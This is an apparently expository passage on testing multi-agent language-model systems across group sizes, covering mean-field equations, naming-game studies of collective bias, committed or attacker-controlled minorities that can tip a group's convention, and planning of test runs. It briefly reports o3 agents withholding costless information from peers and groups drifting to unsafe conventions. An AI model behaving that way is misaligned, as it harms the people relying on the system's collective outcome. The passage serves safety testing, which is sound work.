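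The formula is useful for planning because parameters fitted to teams of 2, 3 and 5 predicted the results for 7 to 30 agents with average errors of 5 to 12 per cent for three model families. A constant correlation did almost as well, with errors of 7 to 14 per cent, so b matters mainly for tasks like GSM-Hard. The paper's R² values, above 0.99 in most cases, are weaker evidence of a good fit than they seem, because N_eff/N falls steeply with N and small teams dominate the fit. For the mixed team on MMLU-Hard, the fitted curve gives an effective size of 1.8 at 30 agents, but the measured size was 1.34.

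These effective sizes measure the diversity of answers, not noise, so a team with an effective size near 1 can still be highly predictable. On MMLU-Hard, copies of Qwen that sampled independently and had not yet communicated already had c = 0.93, or an effective size of about 1.1. They agreed because the model nearly always gives the same answer to a given question. If 30 independent copies each pick a particular answer with probability 0.97, the effective size is about 1.1, but the share picking it fluctuates by only 3 percentage points, as expected for 30 independent agents.

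Bertalanič and Fortuna come closer to measuring noise by correcting for each question's difficulty, which they estimate from the agents' first answers. After debate, the remaining correlation in whether agents were right was 0.74 on MMLU-Hard and 0.49 on GPQA. When agents saw unrelated answers instead, it was 0.04 and −0.23. Debate clearly makes the agents' final answers depend on one another. But some of this correlation may be systematic, since a debate that always turned a 60 per cent majority into unanimity would produce it without any randomness. Repeating the debate on each question would show how often the outcome changes.

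### Three or four agents competing for a resource

The same distinction matters for shared infrastructure. *Three AI-agents walk into a bar* (Mori and Johnson, 2026) studied groups of three or four agents that repeatedly decided, without communicating, whether to request one unit of a limited resource. Agents benefited from requesting only if the total stayed within capacity. With four agents and a capacity of two, agents that request at random half the time overload the system in 31 per cent of rounds. Groups of smaller language models did so in 54 per cent of rounds, and groups of larger ones, such as GPT-4 Turbo and Claude Sonnet 4.5, in 72.5 per cent.

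Mori and Johnson attribute the excess to correlated reasoning. Agents that see the same recent history and reason alike tend to make requests at the same time, which multiplies the variance of demand by 1 + (N−1)r. They also warn that the gap between larger and smaller models may have other causes, because their 43 runs also varied group size, capacity, personality prompts and randomization method.

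Correlation cannot fully explain even the difference from random agents. An overload requires at least three requests, so an overload rate of 72.5 per cent implies an average of at least 2.2 requests per round, which is above capacity. Four independent agents, each requesting 74 per cent of the time, would produce about the same rate without any correlation.

The measured correlations also point to a shared tendency. In groups of three with a capacity of one, agents told to be optimistic overloaded the system in 89 per cent of rounds. Yet their diversity index was about 2.98, close to the value of 3 for uncorrelated agents. Mori and Johnson caution that this index reflects only small fluctuations around a very high request rate. Three independent agents that each request 80 per cent of the time would overload the system about as often.

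The two causes need different remedies. If agents request too often on average, a deterministic model with the correct response function will predict the overload, and the designer has to lower the request rate. If average demand is right but requests arrive together, the model will miss the overloads, and the designer has to make the requests less synchronized, for example by having each agent randomize its final decision separately.

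### What each agent sees

Whether adding agents makes a mean-field model more accurate depends on how the agents share information. In Itkin's classification, the model's error falls as 1/√N if all agents react to one population-wide signal, but not if they react to community feeds or to their neighbours in a network.

Itkin tested this with response functions fitted to DeepSeek's decisions in a simulated economy. The agents received a signal with errors of a fixed size, either private to each agent or shared by everyone in a community. For decisions about how much to consume, private errors averaged out as 1/√N. Shared errors did not shrink as N grew, but fell as one over the square root of the number of communities. Suppose a community's shared error moves its members' choices by 10 points in a typical round. The mean-field prediction is then off by about 4 points on average with 4 communities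 and 2 points with 16, whether each community has ten members or ten thousand.

The effective number of independent agents, N_eff, gives the same result. If agents' deviations have correlation r within each of B equal communities and none between them, N_eff cannot exceed B/r. A thousand agents in four communities with r = 0.1 fluctuate about as much as 39 independent agents.

Itkin repeated the test on 13 sets of answers from models by five companies. In 12 of them, the error from a common signal averaged out, community errors left an error floor, and modeling each community separately removed that floor. The exception was GPT-4o mini, for which modeling the communities separately helped less than predicted.

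Two predictions failed for DeepSeek's decisions about whether to work. With private errors, the mean-field error stayed at 0.018 from 100 agents to 3,200 instead of shrinking. With community errors, going from 5 communities to 80 roughly halved the mean-field error instead of cutting it to a quarter. Both failed because the response curve bends, so the average response to many slightly different signals differs from the response to the average signal. By Itkin's formula, this difference exceeds the error from chance beyond about 29 agents for the work decision, but only beyond about 25,000 for the consumption curve, which is nearly straight. Averaging the response function over the spread of signals before putting it into the equation corrects the problem.

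Even a global signal can make a deterministic forecast wrong if the signal fluctuates, as a news feed or a market price does. The equation may still be accurate once the signal is known, so the analyst can run it for many possible histories of the signal and report the range of results instead of a single curve.

Network structure matters less when a strong bias pulls all agents the same way. Dhayalkar (2026), in *Network Topology Does Not Matter*, measured how eight small open models, with 0.5 to 9 billion parameters, change their confidence in a claim after hearing a peer's estimate. In groups of 12 real agents, changing the network moved the group's final confidence in false claims by at most 0.11 on a scale from 0 to 1, while changing the model moved it by up to 0.82. The agents in each group shared the same bias, so every part of the network drifted in the same direction. Itkin's communities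 differ because each receives its own misleading signal, so the two results are compatible.

### Agents that never change their choice

Some agents ignore what others do, because of a fixed instruction, a cached answer or an attacker's control. Mobilia, Petersen and Redner (2007), in *On the Role of Zealotry in the Voter Model*, added such agents to a population in which everyone else copies at random. If stubborn supporters of A and B make up shares z_A and z_B of the group, A's overall share x follows

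dx/dt = z_A(1−x) − z_B·x.

With equal numbers on each side, the equation predicts an even split. The actual group keeps moving, because the flexible agents continue to copy one another. Let Z be the number of stubborn agents on each side, s the share of flexible agents in the group, and m the lead among the flexible agents. In the long run, the probability of a lead m is proportional to

(1/s − m²)^(Z−1).

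For Z = 1 the exponent is zero, so every split is equally likely, even in a group of a million. For larger Z, with N much larger than Z, the variance of the share is 1/[4(2Z+1)]. A group of 2Z + 1 independent agents would have the same variance, so the effective number of independent agents depends on the number of stubborn agents, not the total.

| Stubborn agents on each side | Effective number of agents | Standard deviation of A's share |
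|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 29 points |
| 5 | 11 | 15 points |
| 50 | 101 | 5 points |

With a few stubborn agents on each side, the deterministic prediction therefore eventually fails at any population size, though in a large group this takes time. In a group of a thousand agents with one stubborn agent on each side, the effect of the starting split takes about 500 rounds to fade, and the equation remains a good guide for runs much shorter than that. If the stubborn agents make up a fixed share of the group, their number grows with N and the long-run prediction improves.

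Unequal numbers of stubborn agents shift the average share. With three stubborn agents for A and one for B, A's share averages 75 per cent in the long run, whatever the group size or starting split, but its standard deviation is still 19 points. If all the stubborn agents support A, the other agents eventually support it too.

The occasional independent choices in Kirman's model have the same effect as stubborn agents. If N agents switch spontaneously at rate a and copy at rate c, the switching is equivalent to aN/c stubborn agents on each side. That number is 1 at the boundary size c/a, where every split is equally common. *Zealots in the mean-field noisy voter model* (2017) studies groups with both spontaneous switching and stubborn agents. When agents respond more than proportionally to majorities, a few stubborn agents may not keep the group near an even split. *Opinion dynamics* describes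 one such model, in which the group is usually near one of two opposing majorities until the number of stubborn agents passes a critical level.

### Committed minorities among language models

Two studies of language models appear to conflict on how much stubborn agents can influence a group. In *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations*, Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2025) started with groups of 24 or 48 agents that all agreed on one of two names, then added agents that always used the other. Pairs of agents earned points for choosing the same name and lost points otherwise. Once the committed minority was large enough, the whole group adopted its name.

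The share of committed agents needed to make a group switch names ranged from 2 per cent (one agent in 48) for Llama 3 70B to 67 per cent for Llama 2 70B. It depended on which name the group already used, because each model tended to favour one of the two. Groups of Llama 3.1 70B abandoned the less favoured name without any committed agents. For most models, a share counted as large enough only if the group switched within 30 rounds, so a smaller share might succeed in a longer run.

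In simulations of 10,000 agents with the measured response functions, Dhayalkar found that stubborn agents mostly blocked agreement. Up to 10 per cent of agents stayed at 95 per cent confidence in a claim. After 30 rounds, they had moved the group's average confidence by at most 0.15. But the share of runs that reached consensus fell from 91 to 17 per cent for Qwen2.5 3B and from 100 per cent to zero for Llama 3.1 8B. In the voter model, by contrast, stubborn agents who make up 10 per cent of the group win over about 95 per cent of their opponents in 30 rounds if none of those opponents is stubborn.

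Part of the loss of consensus may come from how consensus is defined, as a standard deviation of confidence below 0.12. If the standard deviation includes the stubborn agents, 10 per cent of agents at 0.95 push it above that limit whenever the other 90 per cent agree on a value below 0.55. Some of these groups may therefore have agreed about as well as before, apart from the stubborn agents.

The tasks also differ in ways that favour the minority in the naming game. Its agents had a reason to match their partners, and neither name was more correct. They remembered only their last three to five interactions, so a few meetings with committed agents could fill most of an agent's memory. Dhayalkar's agents gained nothing by agreeing, and they judged factual claims that the models already tended to accept or reject. They could also move part of the way towards a peer instead of switching sides.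 Many of the successful minorities in the naming game were also larger than the 10 per cent Dhayalkar tested.

A small committed minority is therefore likely to be most dangerous where agents coordinate on something arbitrary, such as a file format or a message protocol, and less able to change the outcome where the model strongly tends toward one answer. A direct test is to fix the choice of one agent, then two, and so on, using the same task and memory length as in deployment. Since a single agent was enough in one case, the test should start at one even in a large group.

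## Repeating the test across group sizes

The calculations so far depend on measured responses, an assumption about who meets whom and an estimate of how independent the agents are. An error in any of these can have no visible effect at one group size and a large effect at another, so the analyst should check the predictions by running or simulating the group at several sizes. The most complete example is *Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems*, which Flint, Aiello, Pastor-Satorras and Baronchelli published in final form in August 2026. Their simulations range from two agents to a million, according to a press release by Quadir for City St George's, University of London.

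### The naming game and its simulation

The agents play a naming game with two allowed words, using the rules of an earlier experiment by Ashery and colleagues. In each interaction, two randomly selected agents each choose a word at the same time. Each gains 100 points if the words match and loses 50 if they differ. An agent remembers its last five interactions, and all memories start empty. The prompt describes a game against one partner and never mentions a population, so the agents cannot respond to the size of their group, and any effect of size must come from chance and the course of the interactions.

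Flint and colleagues tested GPT-4o, Microsoft's Phi-4, Qwen's QwQ-32B and Llama 3.1 70B on eleven word pairs, such as man/woman and straight/gay, for which language models are known to show social bias. Every group consisted of copies of one model.

Querying a language model for every choice in a large group would take far too much computation. But an agent remembers at most five interactions, and each adds one of four combinations of its own word and its partner's, so its memory can take only 1,365 forms. For each form, Flint and colleagues recorded the model's probabilities for the two words in a table. A simulated agent looks up its current memory and draws a word with the stored probability, so the simulation keeps the randomness of the real game without calling the model again.

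A round consists of N interactions, or two per agent on average. A group has reached consensus when at least 98 per cent of its last 3N interactions were matches. A run without consensus stops after 1,000 rounds.

### How the odds changed

With an empty memory, GPT-4o has almost no preference between the words White and African. Groups of GPT-4o agents still favoured African, and larger groups favoured it more strongly.

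| Agents | Runs won by African | Runs won by White |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 59.9% | 40.1% |
| 10 | 72.0% | 28.0% |
| 100 | 98.1% | 1.9% |
| 1,000 | 100% | 0% |

The last row is rounded to three significant figures, so White could have won one run in several hundred.

The same trend appeared for every model and word pair. Above some group size, all runs that reached consensus ended with the same word, which Flint and colleagues call the strong word. That size was 2 for Llama with short/tall and about 10,000 for Qwen with Black/White. The group size above which an analyst can ignore chance therefore depends on the model and word pair, even within one game and one prompt.

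Extrapolating from the smallest groups is also unsafe. An analyst who knew only the 59.9 per cent result for three agents would predict 79 per cent for ten agents and near-certainty for a hundred using Tanaka's crossover formula, but 68 and 93 per cent using the formula for strong majority followers. The simulated results lie between these two sets of predictions.

Testing a single agent would have been even less informative. In groups of 24, interaction sometimes amplified an individual preference, sometimes created a preference among neutral agents and sometimes reversed one. When the choice was between "her" and "his", single agents had nearly the same preferences across all four models, but Qwen and Phi groups favoured "her" while GPT-4o and Llama groups favoured "his". A standard naming game whose agents have a fixed preference produces only amplification. The other two effects depend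 on how a model's choices change as its memory fills, so the analyst has to measure the model's choices under many different memories.

Llama with straight/gay is the clearest example of a change at one particular size. A single Llama agent prefers "straight", and the preference reverses to "gay" only in groups of six or more. The times to consensus suggest a reason. In a small group, a word that gets a slight lead in the first few interactions fills most agents' memories and wins within a few rounds. Agents make their first choices with empty memories, so the winner depends on luck and on the model's initial preference. In a larger group, early luck rarely decides the winner, and the agents spend longer with mixed memories, which gives their responses to those memories time to favour the other word.

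### What the mean-field equation got right

The mean-field equation for this game, given in the first section, tracks the share of agents with each possible memory. An agent with memory i says the first word with probability q(i), taken from the same table the simulation uses. When it meets an agent with memory j, both say the first word with probability q(i)q(j). In that case, the first agent adds the match to its memory, dropping the oldest entry if the memory is full. The other three outcomes work the same way. Since the equation and the simulation use the same response probabilities, any difference between their results comes from the finite number of agents.

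Consensus on a word is a resting point of the equation if agents that remember only that word always repeat it. To test whether the consensus is stable, Flint and colleagues considered a population in which a tiny share of agents have other memories. That share changes roughly as exp(λt), where t is the number of interactions per agent and λ is the largest eigenvalue of the linearised equation. The consensus is stable if λ is negative, because the minority then dies out, but the minority grows if λ is positive.

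The 2025 preprint of *Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems* lists these eigenvalues. Five cases show the range of predictions:

| Model and words | λ at consensus on the first word | λ at consensus on the second word |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, White/African | −0.616 | −0.918 |
| Llama, straight/gay | 0.255 | −0.060 |
| Llama, less/more | 0.207 | 0.169 |
| Llama, old/young | 0.000 | 0.048 |
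| Qwen, husband/wife | 0.000 | −0.041 |

For GPT-4o, both consensus states are stable, so the eigenvalues do not determine which one the equation predicts. The analyst has to solve the equation from the actual starting point, where every agent's memory is empty, and see which consensus the solution approaches.

In the equation for Llama with straight/gay, only consensus on "gay" is stable. Near consensus on "straight", a small minority grows by about 29 per cent per interaction per agent, so a very large group cannot settle there. But a small group, such as five agents, can settle there permanently. If the last agents with "gay" in their memories happen to lose it, every agent remembers only "straight" and nothing brings "gay" back.

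The analysis also explains why large Llama groups failed to reach consensus on two word pairs. With less/more, both consensus states are unstable. With old/young, one is unstable and the other is marginal, meaning that λ rounds to zero and the linear analysis cannot determine whether a small minority would die out. With husband/wife, large Qwen groups reliably agreed on the strong word, but a few runs with small groups never reached consensus. Consensus on the weak word is marginal, so a small group that moves close to it by chance may fail to settle.

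The equation predicted which word would win in large groups and on which pairs of words those groups would not agree. It did not give the odds for small groups, and the word it predicted was not the most likely to win among two to five Llama agents. Group size, N, does not appear in the equation, so it could not show whether its predictions would become reliable at two agents or at 10,000. Flint and colleagues needed the simulation to find that size.

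### How far the results apply

None of the four language models is current, so an analyst should not apply these thresholds to a new deployment, though the method is easier to transfer.

Flint and colleagues point out several other limits. All agents in a group were identical, any agent could meet any other, and there were only two options. The agents' preferences may differ in a more realistic task. "Misalignment" here means a gap between what agents choose individually and what their group settles on, not a departure from human values. Flint and colleagues make no claim about which word a group should choose.

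Within those limits, the main pattern held under changes to the payoffs, the memory length and the temperature. When agents could add short explanations of their choices, groups of neutral agents still developed a preference that grew stronger with group size. Flint and colleagues did not establish whether reversals occur in that version, which is expensive to run.

### Choosing the sizes

An analyst planning a similar test should space the group sizes geometrically, so that each is a fixed multiple of the one before. Random fluctuations shrink as 1/√N, so going from 5 agents to 10 reduces them by the same factor as going from 50 to 100. A test at every multiple of 10 up to 100 would use most of its runs on groups that behave almost alike, and would have missed Llama's reversal at six agents.

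The tests should include the planned size, and the other sizes can be found by halving and doubling it. For a deployment of 50 agents that might grow to 200, this gives 3, 6, 12, 25, 50, 100 and 200. The sizes in between matter because "the behaviour can change qualitatively along the way," as Baronchelli, the study's senior author, says in Quadir's press release.

If two neighbouring sizes have different favourites, the analyst should test sizes between them. In *Cooperation Without Adaptation*, which studies a game with payoffs, imitation favours Qwen3-235B, the model that contributes least, when all six agents share one table. When the risk of missing the group's target is moderate or high, imitation favours Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite instead once there are seven or eight agents. Tests at 6 and 12 would reveal a change, and two more, at 9 and then at 7, would come close to locating it.

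A series of doublings can also contain only even group sizes, and even-sized groups may behave differently from odd-sized ones. Ten agents that choose by coin toss tie 25 per cent of the time, while eleven never tie. De Nobili (2026), in *Collective Alignment in LLM Multi-Agent Systems*, found a subtler effect among agents on a square grid, each of which saw only its four neighbours. The relation between size and fluctuations differed between grids with an odd number of agents per side and those with an even number, so the main analysis used only even grids. For a deployment, it is safer to test both an odd and an even group size close to the planned one.

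The number of model calls in direct runs grows quickly with group size. In a naming game that lasts ten rounds, a group of N agents makes 20N calls. With 300 runs at each of the seven sizes above, the total is about 2.4 million calls, half of them for the groups of 200. On De Nobili's grids, the number of rounds also had to grow with N, so doubling the number of agents quadrupled the calls. The study used about a billion calls on three small open models, for groups of 100 to 1,225 agents. A practical compromise is to run small groups directly and simulate the large ones.

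### How many runs each size needs

The number of runs depends on the difference the analyst wants to detect. Suppose an option wins with probability p₁ at one size and p₂ at another. For an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5 per cent significance level, each size needs roughly

7.85·[p₁(1−p₁) + p₂(1−p₂)]/(p₁ − p₂)²

runs. For GPT-4o's 59.9 and 72.0 per cent, that is about 240 runs at each size. With 50 runs, the chance of detecting the difference is only one in four. A larger contrast needs far fewer runs, and about 30 are enough to distinguish 72.0 from 98.1 per cent.

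Seven sizes allow six comparisons between neighbours, with about a one in four chance of at least one false alarm. A stricter threshold for each comparison corrects this but raises the number of runs needed from 240 to about 370. If the analyst expects a steady trend, fitting one curve to all the sizes uses the runs more efficiently, though it may hide a sudden reversal.

If a rare event happens with probability p in each run, the chance of seeing it at least once in R runs is 1 − (1−p)^R. For a 95 per cent chance, R must be about 3/p, so a 1 per cent event takes about 300 runs and a 0.1 per cent event about 3,000. If 300 runs show no failure, the analyst can conclude with 95 per cent confidence only that the failure rate is below 1 per cent.

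The group size at which an outcome appears certain therefore depends on the number of runs. Among 100 GPT-4o agents, White wins 1.9 per cent of the time. Fifty runs would have a 38 per cent chance of including no wins for White, and the analyst might then report that 100 agents always choose African. A thousand runs would include about 19 wins for White. Reports of a threshold should include the number of runs.

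Experiments with live language models often use very few runs. In *Multi-LLM Systems Exhibit Robust Semantic Collapse*, Kong, Lai and colleagues (2026) studied whether groups of models, including some from the GPT-5.6 family, keep producing new ideas in long open-ended conversations. They compared groups of 1, 5 and 10 with their standard group of three and found no reliable gain in the diversity of meaning within a conversation. Most of their conditions had three runs each. If a yes-or-no outcome never occurs in three runs, its true rate could still be as high as 63 per cent. They measured diversity on a continuous scale, which gives more information per run, but three runs can still miss a moderate effect of group size.

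More agents or longer conversations do not replace additional runs. The agents in one group influence one another, so five runs of a hundred agents provide only five observations for estimating how often an option wins.

### Why averages are not enough

Nearly all the groups of three GPT-4o agents ended their runs agreeing on one word, about 60 per cent of them on African and the rest on White. African's average share was therefore about 60 per cent, the same as if every group had ended with a lasting 60–40 mixture. The standard deviation between runs distinguishes the two cases, because it is 49 percentage points for the split between unanimous groups and close to zero for the lasting mixture. If White stood for an unsafe procedure, about 40 per cent of the groups would have adopted it completely, even though the average suggests a safe majority in every group.

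A histogram of final shares shows the split, but it can mislead if it combines different conditions. De Nobili swapped the meanings of "yes" and "no" in half the runs to separate a preference for a word from the influence of neighbours. With 400 agents based on Llama 3.1 8B, the lead was about 0.8 under one labelling and −0.8 under the other, because the model favoured the same word every time. The average was near zero, as if the groups had been evenly divided. The labelling determined the winner, but the combined histogram has two peaks, which could be mistaken for the effect of chance. For Mistral 7B, the two leads were about 1.0 and −0.5, so their average of 0.25 was far from both.

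For each group size and condition, the analyst should report how many runs each option won, how many ended without consensus and how the final shares were distributed. The analyst should also report the distribution of times to consensus separately for each winner, because Flint and colleagues found that in larger groups, runs won by the weak word typically took longer than runs won by the strong one. An experiment that stops early and counts only finished runs will therefore exclude a larger share of the weak word's wins than of the strong word's, and overstate how predictable the group is.

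### Checking a simulation against real agents

A surrogate is a simulation that replaces the language model with a table or a formula. It makes thousands of large runs practical, but more runs cannot correct an error in the table. The preprint by Flint and colleagues describes two kinds of checks.

The first check compared individual choices. For Phi-4 with his/her and a memory shortened to three interactions, the researchers generated 1,000 real answers for each of the 64 full memories. The real frequencies differed significantly from the stored probabilities for four of the memories. About three such differences would be expected by chance at the 5 per cent level, so the table passed this check.

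The second compared whole groups at several sizes, for two word pairs with Phi-4 and one with Llama. The simulated and real results were close. But each real data point came from 50 runs with Phi-4 or 20 with Llama, so the margin of error is up to 14 percentage points for Phi-4 and 22 for Llama. That many runs can reveal a badly wrong surrogate, but can't confirm a figure such as 59.9 per cent. A margin of five points requires about 400 direct runs.

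Agreement in very small groups is also a weak test of a surrogate, because a slight error in its responses hardly affects groups of that size. In the earlier example from Tanaka's model, detecting a weak bias took about 300 runs with 8 agents but only about a dozen with 50. Detecting that a surrogate has missed such a bias would take the same number of runs. The analyst should therefore include some direct runs at the largest group size the budget allows.

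The quantity used for the comparison has to depend on how the agents behave. Itkin's simulated economy from the previous section is a rebuilt version of EconAgent, in which language models make the households' decisions. Output in this economy follows almost directly from the number of people working, so it correlates strongly with unemployment even when households decide whether to work by coin toss. The correlation was −0.998 with coin tosses, compared with −0.918 in the original study, where it had looked like a realistic result. Reproducing this correlation is therefore not evidence that a surrogate captures the agents' behavior. Replacing the agents with coin tosses takes little compute and can identify such quantities before they are used as tests.

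Itkin's other results show why the comparison should use the same group size and the same kind of prompt. The correlation between unemployment and inflation does depend on the agents' decisions. In a surrogate fitted to DeepSeek, the correlation strengthened from −0.34 with 20 agents to −0.61 with 500, even though the fitted responses were the same. With 100 agents, it was −0.43 when DeepSeek had answered directly and −0.73 when it had reasoned first. The table used by Flint and colleagues comes from prompts that ask for an answer before an explanation, so a similar table might not describe agents that reason before they choose.

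A table becomes impractical as agents remember more interactions. Extending the naming game from five remembered interactions to ten would increase the number of possible memories from 1,365 to about 1.4 million, and conversations in ordinary language cannot be listed at all. A fitted formula can replace the table, but it still has to include earlier interactions. When Itkin measured how DeepSeek revised an attitude, earlier interactions had about half as much weight as the latest one. A surrogate that used only the latest message would have missed their influence.

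Finally, the analyst should use the same hardware and model version for every group size. De Nobili observed that one model with identical prompts and random seeds can give slightly different scores on different types of graphics processor, and that these differences can build up over many updates into small systematic shifts. If small groups run on one type of processor and large groups on another, such a shift could look like an effect of group size. If only the provider can run the model, the analyst can mix runs of different sizes in random order, so that an unannounced change to the model affects all sizes.

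## Choosing which deployment sizes to analyse

To choose group sizes for testing, an analyst has to know how many agents can influence one another, which is N in the formulas. Operators usually state how many agents run at once instead. Three hundred agents running at once may form one population of 300, 60 populations of five, or 300 populations of one.

### How many agents interact

Groups whose members talk directly to one another are usually small. Debates among language models typically have 3 to 10 members, according to Okawa. For coding, Anthropic's *Orchestrate teams of Claude Code sessions* recommends starting with three to five teammates. They can message one another by name and work with a lead agent, so a team with five teammates has a population of six.

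Larger systems often restrict communication. Moonshot AI's *Agent Swarm* describes a product that runs up to 300 sub-agents at once. Each keeps its own notes and reports only its main conclusions to an orchestrator, the agent that divides up the work, so one sub-agent can influence another only if the orchestrator passes something on. Anthropic's *Orchestrate subagents at scale with dynamic workflows* describes runs in which a script directs dozens to hundreds of agents. N is 1 if each agent checks one file and never sees the others' results, but larger if the script makes agents review one another's findings.

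Agents that never run at the same time can also belong to one population. In *Ingest*, zby's notes on an early version of Anthropic's workflows list limits of 1,000 agents per run and 16 running at once. If later agents read what earlier ones wrote, N could be closer to 1,000 than to 16.

Agents can also influence one another without exchanging messages. Lin reports in *Towards self-driving codebases* that most runs of the coding-agent swarms built by the software company Cursor peaked at several hundred agents. The agents that wrote the code did not communicate with one another, but they changed the same codebase. In one run of this older system, 1,173 agents worked on a single file, Lin reports in *Agent swarms and the new model economics*. A newer version gives every agent a guide that other agents have written, so one agent's advice can reach all those that start later. If a habit spreads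 through the code or the guide, N can be the size of the whole swarm.

Totals for a company or project can also combine separate populations. A Cursor engineer told Simon Willison that about 2,000 agents were running at the peak of the project. Since each run had its own machine and most runs peaked at several hundred agents, the 2,000 agents may have been spread across several runs.

Agent marketplaces and social networks have no typical size, and the number of registered accounts is only an upper limit on N. Two sellers in unrelated categories may never affect each other, but agents are connected when they respond to the same price or ranking, or share a resource. For example, Willis and colleagues describe assistants that work for different users and never communicate, but slow one another down by overusing the same online service. They also mention a real case in which AI companies' web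 crawlers, competing for training data, overloaded small code-hosting sites.

| Deployment | Agents running at once | What connects them | Population size |
|---|---|---|---|
| Debate panel | 3–10 | Each other's answers | 3–10 |
| Coding team | 3–5 and a lead | Messages and a task list | 4–6 |
| Sub-agent swarm | Up to 300 | The orchestrator | 1 if it passes nothing on, up to the whole swarm if it does |
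| Coding swarm | Several hundred per run | Shared code and documents | Everyone who reads the same material |
| Marketplace | Varies | Prices, rankings and shared resources | Everyone who responds to the same ones |
| Social network | Varies | Posts, replies and feeds | Everyone a post can reach, directly or through others |

A change in settings can also change N. When a user of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool, turns on agent teams, any helper the main agent names becomes a teammate, so a team can form without anyone asking for one. Moonshot AI's *Kimi Introduces Agent Swarm* announced a plan to let sub-agents communicate directly, which could turn hundreds of separate agents into one population. Anthropic advises users to choose a set-up by asking who coordinates the work, whether the agents need to communicate and whether they edit the same files, and an analyst can use the same questions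 to find N.

### Ten thousand groups of eight and one population of 80,000

Suppose 80,000 agents, evenly split between options A and B, copy one another as in the first section, with a slight bias toward A. After comparing results with an agent using the other option, a B-user switches with probability 0.52 and an A-user with probability 0.48. A group of eight of these agents, also evenly split, has a 58 per cent chance of settling on A, as in the earlier naming-game example, and the crossover size is again 25 agents.

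If the agents work in 10,000 separate groups of eight, about 4,200 groups settle on B. Nobody can predict what a particular group will choose, but in 95 per cent of such deployments the total would be between 4,100 and 4,300. If all 80,000 agents are connected, the chance that B wins is about exp(−3,200), which is effectively zero. The deterministic equation is the same in both cases and predicts that every agent ends up with A.

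Suppose B is unsafe. For the separate groups, the analyst needs the failure rate per group, which a few hundred runs with eight agents can provide. Multiplying that rate by the number of groups gives the expected number of failures. For the connected population, a failure rate is much less informative because nearly every run from the same start ends the same way. The analyst instead has to work out what that outcome is, which depends on the direction of the bias, the starting shares and any other stable states.

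A mistake about the direction of the bias is far more serious for the connected population. If the agents actually lean toward B, the number of failing groups rises from 4,200 to 5,800, but the number of connected agents using B rises from none to 80,000. An 80 per cent chance of detecting a bias this small requires about 4,900 observed comparisons.

The difference between the two deployments also takes time to appear. After ten comparisons per agent, the average group of eight is unanimous, but the large population is only 60 per cent A. About 32,000 of its agents use B, nearly as many as the 34,000 that end up with B in the separate groups. The large population takes about 115 comparisons per agent to reach 99 per cent A, so it would still be divided at the end of a shorter deployment.

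The outcome also depends on how the population reached its size. Suppose it began with eight agents, which agreed on an option before anyone else joined, and every newcomer adopted that option. There is then a 42 per cent chance that all 80,000 agents use B, which an analyst who simulated 80,000 undecided agents would not predict. If 10,000 groups of eight instead settle separately and then merge, the merged population starts with 58 per cent on A, and nearly all the B-users switch within another hundred or so comparisons per agent.

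### Which sizes deserve testing first

Small groups are an obvious place to start because many deployments are small, their outcomes vary and testing them directly takes little compute. Three hundred runs with eight agents would estimate the 42 per cent failure rate to within about 6 percentage points. But the same runs might not even show that the agents favour A, so they are weak evidence about a larger population. Each failure also affects only eight agents, although 4,200 small failures can do more harm than one large failure.

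Intermediate sizes are worth analysing because some problems appear only once a group is large enough. *Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems* warns that current testing may miss risks that arise only at particular sizes. Flint, its first author, says in Quadir's press release that this happened "not because anyone was careless, but because nobody thought to vary the number".

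*More Capable, Less Cooperative?* (Yadav, Black and Sourbut, 2026) tested whether agents share information when they lose nothing by doing so, but only in groups of ten, with five runs per model. Groups of OpenAI's o3 completed 17 per cent as many tasks as perfectly cooperative agents, compared with 50 per cent for the less capable o3-mini. Five runs were enough to establish that difference, but testing a single group size cannot show whether agents share less in larger groups.

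Practical coordination can also fail as a group grows. Lin's *Scaling long-running autonomous coding* describes agents that claimed tasks through a shared file, which only one agent could use at a time. Twenty agents did the work of two or three because they spent most of their time waiting. This problem could easily have gone unnoticed in a test with three agents.

However, there is no fixed range of intermediate sizes to test, because the thresholds that Flint and colleagues found varied widely between models and word pairs. Many effects that first appear at an intermediate size persist in larger groups, so a test with a hundred agents would also have found Llama's reversal from "straight" to "gay". Some effects disappear again in larger groups, such as the advantage of a lone A-user in the stag hunt with weak imitation, and an analyst needs to sweep across sizes to find them. But an operator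 that will only run groups of five can ignore effects that appear only in larger groups.

The main concern about large connected populations is how severe a failure would be. Flint and colleagues cite the *International AI Safety Report 2025* as warning of systemic failures and misaligned collective behaviour in multi-agent systems. Suppose each of 10,000 separate groups of eight agents has a 1 per cent chance of failing, and so does a single population of 80,000. The expected number of affected agents is 800 either way. With separate groups, about a hundred fail, and the operator can learn from the first few and fix the rest. If the single population fails, all 80,000 agents fail together.

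On the other hand, chance has the least influence in large populations, and many large deployments are less connected than they look. Testing 50,000 agents together would be wasteful if they only interact in groups of five. A large population can also change slowly enough for its operator to notice and intervene, as in the example where the large population needs 115 comparisons per agent to settle.

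Another view is that analysts do not have to choose a size, because they can simulate any N from responses measured once, as Flint and colleagues did. The main weakness is that such a simulation misses any change in behaviour when agents know they are in a larger group. Analysts also cannot use it to predict which sizes will occur or how much harm each outcome would do.

The analysis should start with the planned size, because a test at any other size needs an extra argument to show that it applies to the planned deployment. Simulation, checked against direct runs, is the best way to cover other sizes. If the agents could plausibly form a large connected population, that population should have its own analysis, even when the current deployment consists of small groups.

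### A decision procedure

1. **Find the planned population size.** Trace how one agent's choice could reach another, through messages, files, memory, prices or a coordinator. N can differ between decisions within the same deployment.
2. **Compare N with the crossover size.** In the copying example, the favoured option wins 55 per cent of the time at a fifth of the crossover size and 99.3 per cent at five times the crossover size. Agents that follow majorities strongly need about sixteen times the crossover size to reach 99.3 per cent.
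3. **Compare the run length with the time the group needs to settle and the time it takes to reverse.** A short run may end before the group agrees, while a long one may include several reversals. The Decoder's *Cursor's agent swarm suggests cheaper models can handle most coding* cites a study from late 2025 in which 68 per cent of agents in production use took at most ten steps before a person intervened. A formula for the eventual winner may be irrelevant to such runs.
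4. **Count the separate groups.** If 10,000 groups may produce at most ten failures, the acceptable rate is 0.1 per cent per group, which takes about 3,000 runs without a failure to demonstrate.
5. **Decide how severe a failure would be.** If even one failure is unacceptable, the relevant quantity is the chance of at least one across all the groups. With 10,000 groups that each fail with probability 1 in 10,000, it is 63 per cent.
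6. **Add the sizes that growth or merging could produce.** Simulate these changes from the state the smaller groups are likely to be in at the time, as well as from a fresh start.

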